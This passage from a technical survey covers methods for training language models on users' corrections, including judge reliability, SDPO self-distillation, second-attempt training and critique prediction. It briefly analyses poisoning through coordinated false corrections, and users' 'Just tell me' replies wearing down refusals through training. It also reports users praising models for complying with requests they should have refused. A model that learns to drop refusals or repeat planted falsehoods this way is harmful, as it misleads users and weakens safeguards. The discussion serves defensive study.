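| Keep the one the judge prefers (calculated) | about 76% | about 41% |

For the large model, using the judge would lose around two-thirds of the benefit of the feedback. Using it to label preference pairs would be worse. The judge preferred the answer that still had the problem in 62.8 percent of the 215 cases, so DPO would train the model to repeat the problem instead of correcting it.

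A judge seems to do better when it is given the complaint. Liu and colleagues had a reward model compare new answers to LMSYS questions, written with and without the complaint. It preferred the answer written with the complaint 48 percent of the time when its input included the complaint, and only 19 percent when it didn't. For WildChat the figures were 44 and 9 percent. The checklist made a similar difference in the pairs Shi and colleagues examined. The judge in ILF is also given the feedback, so it is less prone to this problem than a reward model given only the request and the answer.

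A developer could also ask for minimal refinements, so that fewer differences in style could affect the judge's choice. Or they could skip the comparison and always prefer the refinement made with feedback, but even with feedback, the small model left 47 percent of the issues in real complaints unresolved. Checking whether each refinement resolves the complaint, and separately whether it adds new errors, would address both problems if the checks were reliable.

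That check is the study's weakest point when applied to real complaints. Human annotators reviewed 63 of its verdicts on whether a complaint had been resolved, and their agreement with it had a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some of the 215 "unfixed" answers may therefore have been fine, in which case the judge was right to prefer them and the 34 percent figure is too low. On planted errors kappa was 0.81, so the finding that the judge did not choose 19 to 45 percent of genuine fixes is much better supported.

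The range of models was also narrow. Gemini models inserted the errors, wrote half of the refinements and did most of the judging. In a smaller trial with a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, the judge chose the fixed answer 95.2 percent of the time, so the problem may not be general. The researchers had no human judgments of which refinement was better overall, because annotators found the long, technical answers too hard to compare.

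The planted-error study only partly addresses Liu and colleagues' findings. Their reward model didn't favour the answers written with feedback, even when its input included the complaint. Their WildBench scores also measure models after training, and the planted-error study involved no training. It shows that a complaint helps a model repair the answer the complaint is about. A model trained on many such repairs may still answer other people's questions worse, as the vegan recipe example suggests.

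### Whose corrections count

Before testing the real complaints, the researchers applied the relevance filter discussed earlier, which kept 47.9 percent of the extracted feedback. A human annotator checked 165 of the filter's classifications and found 86 percent correct. By this estimate, a developer who trains a shared model on every complaint would be using mostly feedback that shouldn't apply to everyone.

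People who complain aren't a representative sample of users either. Shi and colleagues warn that dissatisfied users are more likely to give feedback, so their data contains little evidence of what satisfied users like. A model trained to fix the complaints of people who want shorter answers could annoy a larger group who were happy with the length and never said so. The sample also depends on the dataset, since many people in LMSYS-Chat-1M were testing models with odd or badly specified tasks, while WildChat is closer to everyday use.

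The test set that Shi and colleagues built makes unusual preferences even less visible. They grouped requests and preferences into 70 clusters and took the ten examples with the most typical preferences from each, because they wanted a model that serves the majority. The test therefore can't show whether training made the model worse for people with uncommon needs.

Some feedback comes from users who want the model to misbehave. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than random ones. In the examples they read, users praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused, and many users in LMSYS-Chat-1M were trying to get past its safety training. A method that rewards praised answers would reinforce this compliance. Shi and colleagues screened some conversations with OpenAI's moderation software and told the models writing preferred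 answers that "The response should be safe." They acknowledge that these measures aren't foolproof.

Neither measure would stop a harmless-looking falsehood. Someone who sells drug D could use many accounts to reply to accurate answers with "You should have said it cures migraine". Each message would look like a factual correction, so it would probably pass the relevance filter too. The developer could check such claims and also limit how much a few accounts can contribute.

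Consent is a separate difficulty. WildChat's users shared their logs in return for free access, but they may not have expected a complaint about one answer to change what a model tells other people. Corrections can also reveal more personal information than questions do, because people explain their circumstances when an answer doesn't suit them. The migraine user might mention their diagnosis or the other medicines they take. Liu and colleagues name leaks of private information as a risk of training on such conversations. Shi and colleagues treat sharing personal details as one of nine signs of satisfaction, so their method deliberately selects some messages of this kind.

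Most of the researchers behind that method worked at Microsoft, which also sells AI assistants, but they used public conversations. A company that wants to train on its own users' corrections could ask for consent when users make them. Hancock and colleagues' chatbot already asked unhappy users what it should have said. The same message could include a notice that replies may be used for training and an option to decline.

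## Learning from what the model would have said after the correction, 2026

To train on a complaint from a chat log, a developer usually has a model rewrite the answer and a judge check the rewrite, and each step loses some corrections. In 2026 several research groups tried training without a rewritten answer. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, add the feedback to the model's prompt and measure how probable each word of its original answer has become. A word that goes from likely to unlikely was probably part of the mistake.

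### Scoring the old answer again

They call the method Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). One model plays two roles. The student has only the request $x$ in its prompt, and the self-teacher is the same model with the feedback $f$ added. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The student writes several answers to a question.
2. The environment, such as software that runs the student's code, returns feedback on each answer.
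3. The training software adds the feedback to the prompt and computes the self-teacher's probabilities at every token of the student's answer. The self-teacher writes nothing new.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the self-teacher's.

The loss is a reverse KL divergence, summed over the positions in the student's answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}}(\theta) = \sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \text{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})]\big).$$

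The stop-gradient operator $\text{sg}$ makes the software treat the self-teacher as a fixed target. Without it, the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

In one example, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes one that includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." With this sentence but no corrected program in its prompt, Qwen3-8B gives a much lower probability to the part of the code that makes the range too long, and nearly the same probability as before to most of the rest.

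The migraine correction would work in the same way. Suppose the model has written "Yes, drug D" and is about to choose the next word. These probabilities are invented, and the last column is the natural logarithm of the second probability divided by the first:

| Next word | Probability without the correction | Probability with the correction | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cures" | 0.60 | 0.06 | −2.3 |
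| "heals" | 0.30 | 0.04 | −2.0 |
| "cut" | 0.10 | 0.90 | +2.2 |

The probability of "cures" falls to a tenth of what it was, so the log-ratio is $\log 0.1$, or about −2.3. At "drug D", which the user did not dispute, the two probabilities should be almost equal and the log-ratio close to zero. SDPO gives a separate number to each possible word at each position, whereas a preference pair gives one label to the whole answer.

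### From a distillation loss to a policy gradient

These log-ratios do the same job as rewards in reinforcement learning. To see why, take one position in the answer. Let $p(u)$ be the student's probability for token $u$ and $q(u)$ the self-teacher's, which stays fixed. The gradient of the loss, meaning the direction in which it rises fastest as the weights change, is

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_u p(u) \log \frac{p(u)}{q(u)} = \sum_u \log \frac{p(u)}{q(u)}\, \nabla_\theta\, p(u) + \sum_u \nabla_\theta\, p(u).$$

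The last sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to one, so their changes cancel. Replacing $\nabla_\theta\, p(u)$ with the equivalent $p(u)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(u)$ leaves

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L} = -\sum_u p(u)\, A(u)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(u), \qquad A(u) = \log \frac{q(u)}{p(u)}.$$

Training moves the weights against this gradient, which makes a token more likely when $A(u)$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. This is the standard policy gradient of reinforcement learning, where $A(u)$ is called the advantage and measures how much better a choice was than expected.

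GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the usual method for training on problems whose answers software can check, calculates advantages much more crudely. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight programs pass their tests, every token in those two gets +0.75 and every token in the other six gets −0.25, including tokens in lines with nothing wrong. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With SDPO, the model can still learn from it if the feedback includes more than the fact that the programs failed.

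The factor $p(u)$ in the gradient weakens the signal from corrections that contain new information. Suppose the student had given "cut" a probability of only 0.001. Its advantage would be 6.8, but the gradient would multiply that by 0.001. The words that should follow, "migraine days in one trial", don't occur in the old answer, so SDPO can't score them until the student happens to write "cut". The student therefore learns what was wrong sooner than it learns what to write instead. A developer could keep the same correction in the self-teacher's prompt while the student writes new answers, because the user still wants the same thing.

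### Results on programs and science questions

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO with Qwen3-8B on 131 programming-contest problems. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, plus a correct program if one of the model's other attempts had produced one. The model solved 27.9 percent of the problems before training, 41.2 percent after GRPO, and 48.8 percent after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. The tests used for feedback were a random half of those used for the final score.

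The experiments also varied the information given to the self-teacher. The third column shows how often the self-teacher's answer produced the same test output as the student's failed attempt.

| Added to the self-teacher's prompt | Self-teacher's accuracy before training | Same output as the failed attempt | Student's accuracy after 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 32.5% | 13.7% | 39.9% |
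| A correct program by the same model | 42.4% | 12.1% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 10.1% | 48.3% |
| Both, and the failed program | 39.3% | 30.0% | 44.5% |

The first row is the closest to a correction on its own, and its 39.9 percent is slightly below what GRPO reached in a full run. So much of SDPO's lead depended on correct programs, and few users include a tested answer when they complain. The last row is consistent with the finding that small models tend to repeat a failed call that is still in their context. The migraine user's sentence quotes the word "cures", so it may have a little of the same effect.

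SDPO can also work without written feedback, using only the model's own correct answers. On science questions and tool use, it averaged 70.2 percent against GRPO's 66.6, with large gains in chemistry. In biology, however, GRPO scored about three points higher with both models tested.

One baseline compared with SDPO is close to ILF. The self-teacher wrote new programs using the feedback, and the student learned to imitate those that passed the tests. This required twice as much generation as SDPO and reached 42.7 percent. The student's average score on tests of unrelated skills fell from 43.5 to 41.4, compared with 42.4 for SDPO.

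SDPO's results on the hardest problems suggest that a model can learn from a correction before it can carry it out. Hübotter and colleagues trained the model separately on each of nine problems that it almost never solved. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2 percent of runs, compared with 41.5 percent for independent attempts and 35.6 percent for a long conversation with feedback. On most of the hard problems in this experiment, the self-teacher couldn't write a single correct program at the start. ILF would have had no correct program to imitate, but the shifts in probability were still accurate enough to improve the next attempts.

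Weaker models benefit less from SDPO. With Qwen3 models, SDPO's lead over GRPO was small for the smallest model and grew with size, and with Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO. This is probably because a model that misunderstands the feedback assigns the wrong advantages. Adding GRPO's advantages to SDPO's helped the weakest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one.

The self-teacher can also drift. If it always uses the student's latest weights, the student learns the teacher's mistakes and passes them back to the teacher. That version scored 36.1 percent at best, and training eventually broke down. Freezing the self-teacher at its original weights gave 48.8 percent. Moving its weights 1 percent of the way toward the student's at each step worked at least as well, with a score of 49.3 percent.

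### Users' next messages as feedback

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) applied SDPO to ordinary conversations, using the user's next message as feedback. These messages are less regular than error messages. The self-teacher's prompt contains the conversation up to the answer, followed by a note that a future user message should guide the reply. The software then scores the old answer. If a user asked for "YES or NO", got a full sentence and complained, the words after "YES" become less likely.

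The method doesn't need a model to first decide whether a message is a complaint, a step that was a large source of error in earlier work on chat logs. If a user asks for an email and then writes "What is 27*4?", the new message should hardly change the probabilities of the words in the email. In the examples that Kleine Buening and colleagues show, advantages after unrelated messages were close to zero, and occasionally slightly positive.

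For training they used WildFeedback, a filtered subset of WildChat, and kept the 14,000 conversations with at least one follow-up. These contained about 50,000 answers followed by a user message. They also drew an unfiltered sample of the same size from WildChat. The table gives the scores of Qwen3-8B.

| Test | Before training | Filtered conversations | Unfiltered conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
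| AlpacaEval 2.0 (answer quality) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small but appear on every test when the conversations are filtered. Without filtering, the gains shrink, and the score on hard prompts, mostly mathematics and programming, drops slightly. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved far more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but lost 1.2 points on hard prompts with the filtered data. Two Olmo models changed little.

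Imitating the logged answers can't explain the improvement, since fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on them cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9. It is harder to tell how much the content of the follow-up messages contributed. Swapping them between conversations would test this, but Kleine Buening and colleagues don't report doing so.

Training on logs also weakens the method in a way that doesn't show in the scores. For simplicity, it uses only the advantage of the token in the answer, not those of the other possible tokens. In the migraine example, it would use −2.3 for "cures" and nothing for "heals" or "cut". Lowering the logit of "cures" raises those of the other words in proportion to their current probabilities, so the logit of "heals" would rise three times as much as that of "cut", even though the correction had made "heals" less likely too.

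This evens out when the student keeps writing new answers, because it will sometimes write "heals" and get a negative advantage for it. The paper's proof that the shortcut is right on average assumes that the student writes the answers this way. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers in WildChat, and each logged answer has only one word at each position.

### Simulated users with fixed tastes

Kleine Buening and colleagues also adapted a model, Qwen3-4B, to one user at a time. Qwen3-8B simulated a user who liked concise, casual summaries for beginners, and commented on each summary that Qwen3-4B wrote. After 50 comments, the trained model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85 percent of the time, and after 200, more than 95 percent. Training worked as well as describing the user's tastes in the prompt, and sometimes better. When the simulated user switched to the opposite tastes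 after 250 comments, the model adapted to them.

In a longer test, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the user, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another, including avoiding emojis and leaving out filler praise. It kept the earlier preferences while it learned the later ones.

Real users would be harder to learn from than the simulated user, which was instructed to comment only on the preferences in its profile, so every message was relevant and consistent. The same model also judged the results and was told to ignore factual correctness, so a casual, concise summary that claimed drug D cures migraine would have beaten an accurate one in a formal style.

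In another of the researchers' examples, a user asks the model to rewrite a draft email "in a formal, professional tone". Informal words such as "Hey" get strongly negative advantages, and the researchers expect the model to write more formally when this user next needs help with a work email. The user would want this from a personal model, but in a model that many people share, it is the same mistake as giving a vegan recipe to everyone who asks for pasta. SDPO has no counterpart to C3PO's near-scope prompts, so the scope of each correction depends on how the weight changes happen to generalize.

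### The claim that SDPO maximizes the user's reward

Developers usually describe alignment as maximizing a reward $r(x, y)$ that represents what the user wants. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that, under idealized assumptions, SDPO does this without anyone having to estimate the reward. They assume first that users pick their next message $o$ by the Boltzmann rule:

$$p(o \mid x, y) = \frac{p(o \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y, o)}}{Z(x, y)}.$$

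Here $p(o \mid x)$ is how common the message is after this request in general, $r(x, y, o)$ is the user's reward from sending it after answer $y$, and $Z(x, y)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Their second assumption is that the model updates on the message by Bayes' rule, as in the theory of the feedback-conditional policy. Seeing the message then multiplies an answer's probability by $p(o \mid x, y)/p(o \mid x)$.

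Taking logarithms and averaging over the messages that users send after $y$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, o)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\right] = r(x, y) - \log Z(x, y).$$

The left-hand side is the average advantage of the whole answer. The algebra is correct, but a higher average advantage doesn't necessarily mean a higher reward, because the last term depends on the answer. In the derivation of DPO, the corresponding term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. Here it doesn't cancel, and it can hide the difference in reward between the two answers.

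Suppose that, across all answers to the migraine question, half of the replies are thanks and half are corrections. An accurate answer draws thanks 90 percent of the time, and a false one draws corrections 90 percent of the time. Under the two assumptions, both answers have the same average advantage, 0.37. This average is the KL divergence between the replies to a given answer and replies in general, so it is high for any answer that draws distinctive replies, whether grateful or angry.

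The second assumption causes a more basic problem because it makes the message evidence of which answer the user was reading. This is also why a complaint made the feedback-conditional policy produce bad answers. Suppose the model says "cures" with probability 0.80, and the migraine correction follows 30 percent of those answers but only 1 percent of the others. By Bayes' rule, the correction raises the probability of "cures" to 0.99. The advantage of "cures" is then +0.2, so training would reinforce the claim the user objected to.

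SDPO avoids this because its prompt presents the message as guidance, and an instruction-tuned model usually treats it that way. So the method works to the extent that the model doesn't behave as the proof assumes. Kleine Buening and colleagues call their assumptions "clearly idealized" and offer the result as an interpretation. The benchmark scores are better evidence for SDPO than the theory is.

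### Training on the second attempt

Song and colleagues, writing at about the same time as Hübotter's group, also use the model's response to feedback but have it write a new answer. The model makes a first attempt $y_0$, reads a critique and makes a second attempt $y_1$. Training then makes $y_1$ more likely as a response to the original request, without the critique in the prompt. That much resembles ILF, but ILF imitates only the best refinement, whereas here bad second attempts count too. The update follows

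$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(x, y_1) - b_0)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\big],$$

where $R$ is the reward and $b_0$ is the average reward of the model's first attempts at the same problem. If a quarter of the first attempts are right, a correct second attempt has a weight of +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25.

Comparing the second attempts with the first provides a training signal until the model succeeds without help. It is more usual to subtract the average reward of the second attempts, but good feedback can make all of them right. Every weight would then be zero, even though this is when the model has the most to learn.

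The model writes its second attempts after seeing the critique, and it might almost never write them without it. Correcting for this exactly would mean weighting each attempt by its probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. Over a long answer, this ratio is a product of hundreds of factors, and it varies so much that it makes training unstable. Song and colleagues leave the weights out and accept some bias. In their tests, this worked better than either of two ways of capping the weights.

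Llama-3.1-8B was the student, and a much larger Qwen model wrote the critiques. These are scores for first attempts, with no feedback in the prompt:

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | Trained on second attempts | Trained to predict critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

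The gains were large on puzzles and stories, where the training and test tasks were alike, and small in mathematics. GRPO didn't use the larger model, which may have had information that the student lacked. But a second attempt alone doesn't explain the gains, because training on second attempts worked less well when the researchers replaced each critique with only a note of whether the answer was correct.

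In the migraine example, training on a second attempt raises the probability of every word in the replacement, "In one trial, drug D cut the number of migraine days". It also reinforces any additions or mistaken omissions in that attempt, unless the reward penalizes them. SDPO compares probabilities within the old answer and needs no reward, but it can't directly teach a sentence that the student has never written.

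No one has directly compared SDPO with the method from Song's group. Hübotter and colleagues list that method among those that train on the teacher's text, which they found much weaker than SDPO. But the version they tested was plain imitation of successful attempts, which Song and colleagues also found weaker than their own method. Song's group objects that SDPO doesn't optimize a reward directly, and that error messages from code, unlike most human feedback, are still available when people use the model.

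### Feedback that follows the answer step by step

SDPO's signal depends on the feedback given to the self-teacher, and a correct answer isn't necessarily the best feedback. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) compared two kinds of feedback on mathematics problems: a reference solution, and a critique that copied the correct steps of the student's own solution word for word and rewrote only the faulty ones. A 32-billion-parameter model with access to the reference solution wrote the critiques for a 1.7-billion-parameter student.

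The table shows each method's best result during training on 30 test problems, with 12 answers to each.

| Training | Average accuracy | Problems on which the most common answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.7% | 26.7% |
| Self-distillation, reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% |
| Self-distillation, step-by-step critique | 35.8% | 56.7% |

The critique beat GRPO by 16.11 percentage points and the reference solution by 5.27, but these differences are less certain than they look. Kara and Ersoy used the test problems to pick the best checkpoint separately for each method and measure, and by the end of training the lead over GRPO was only about 8 points. The lead over the reference solution amounts to 19 answers out of 360. They also chose problems that the student rarely solved, because self-distillation was already known to do best on those.

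Their explanation for the difference is more useful to a developer than the scores. Even when the student's solution was entirely correct, a reference solution in the prompt gave negative advantages to nearly all of its tokens. The reference used other notation and another route, so the self-teacher expected other words. The derivation of the policy gradient shows why this must happen. At any position, the average advantage of the words the student might write is the KL divergence with a minus sign, so every disagreement over phrasing counts against the student's words, on average, as much as a disagreement over facts. (The advantages illustrate the signal and aren't the exact updates here, because Kara and Ersoy trained with forward KL.)

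With the step-by-step critique, correct steps got positive advantages, and the advantages fell sharply just after the error. This depended on the critique repeating the correct steps. When it only labeled a step correct, the advantages on that step turned negative again. Kara and Ersoy suspect that the copied words keep high probabilities because the model tends to continue a passage that already appears in its prompt.

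Hübotter's group had found that showing the self-teacher the whole failed program made the results worse. The two findings are consistent if the copy should stop at the error. For the migraine answer, a model could expand the user's sentence into a marked-up version of the answer that keeps the opening words and replaces only the claim about a cure. The user's sentence doesn't repeat the parts that may stay, so SDPO might lower their probability too. Nobody has tested this on conversations, and the expansion would give a model another chance to misread the user.

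When the student's solution was beyond repair from the start, the critic wrote a completely new one, and the training signal became as diffuse as with a reference solution. The benefit is therefore limited to solutions worth repairing.

### Learning to predict the objection

The last column of Song's results comes from a method that also trains the model to write critiques. Alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, the model is given a request and an answer and learns to predict the critic's comments on them, with a standard fine-tuning loss on the words of the critique. In effect, the model learns from written feedback how to judge answers, without any scores for its judgments.

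Predicting critiques worked better than training on second attempts for puzzles and mathematics, but worse for stories. Song and colleagues argue that when a model rarely succeeds, rewards contain little information about what to change, whereas the model can learn from every critique. Luo's group had earlier seen performance in mathematics collapse when they trained a model to write comments. Song's group combines critique prediction with reinforcement learning on the answers and uses a separate prompt to ask for critiques, which may be why their model kept its ability to solve problems.

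The trained model can also criticize its own answer and try again when nobody else gives feedback. Over up to five rounds, it improved more than a model trained with rewards alone, though most of the benefit came in the first few rounds. The model can't catch some faults on its own. It could learn from many users that "cures" tends to draw objections, but it couldn't predict that drug D had been through one trial, or that the trial counted migraine days.

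### Misreadings and harmful requests

In all these methods, the training signal comes from the model's own interpretation of the correction. If the self-teacher takes the migraine reply as a request for caution about medicine in general, it will lower the probability of "Yes" along with that of "cures", and the student will learn both changes. A developer who uses ILF can read the refinement before training on it, whereas SDPO produces only a number for each token. The developer could ask the self-teacher to write an answer and discard the correction if that answer still contains "cures", but the results on very hard problems suggest that this would also discard some useful feedback.

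A false correction trains the model just as effectively as a true one, because the loss contains no term for whether the message is true. If a user wrongly asks for "cures" and the self-teacher complies, raising the word's probability from 0.06 to 0.60, the word's advantage is +2.3, exactly the reverse of the earlier lesson.

The same goes for a user who answers a refusal with "Just tell me." If the self-teacher would still refuse, the advantages stay near zero. But if the message lowers the probability of refusing from 0.99 to 0.90, the refusal gets an advantage of about −0.1. Thousands of such messages could gradually make the model refuse less, particularly when the self-teacher's weights follow the student's. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO can't distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones. They suggest adding principles for interpreting feedback to the self-teacher's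 prompt, but they didn't test this.

### Signs of damage to reasoning

Self-distillation may also make a model's reasoning worse while shortening its answers. Models trained with SDPO on science questions wrote answers less than a third as long as those from models trained with GRPO, and Hübotter and colleagues present this as more efficient reasoning. In their example, a four-option chemistry question, the GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, including 25 uses of "Wait", and chose the wrong option. The SDPO model chose correctly in 764 tokens, but it did so by noting that such values typically fall between 2 and 3 and picking the only option in that range, which is closer to an educated guess than to a calculation.

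*MulFeRL* cites a 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues for the concern that a student can lose useful habits when it learns to match a teacher that has privileged information. A self-teacher that has seen the solution doesn't need to express doubt or check its work, so it gives lower probability to words such as "wait". Matching it makes the student less likely to use those words, even though the student hasn't seen the solution and may need to stop and check.

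*MulFeRL* compared the methods by training Qwen2.5-7B on 4,000 mathematics problems and averaging its scores over eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning. SDPO reached 38.8 percent and GRPO 39.6, both well above the untrained model's 30.2. SDPO showed no advantage over GRPO, but a gap of less than a point isn't evidence of harm. The paper describes its SDPO baseline as distilling answers written with the feedback in view. If that is accurate, the baseline was closer to Song's use of second attempts than to scoring the original answer. *MulFeRL* tested only one method from Song's group, the one that predicts critiques, and it scored 39.1 percent.

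*MulFeRL*'s own method reached 46.3 percent. It collects feedback only when all the attempts at a problem have failed, has the model try again with the feedback, and updates the weights only if a checker confirms that some of the new attempts are right. A misread critique therefore usually leads to no update, whereas SDPO would train on the misreading. This safeguard requires a checker, which doesn't exist for most of what users complain about in conversation.
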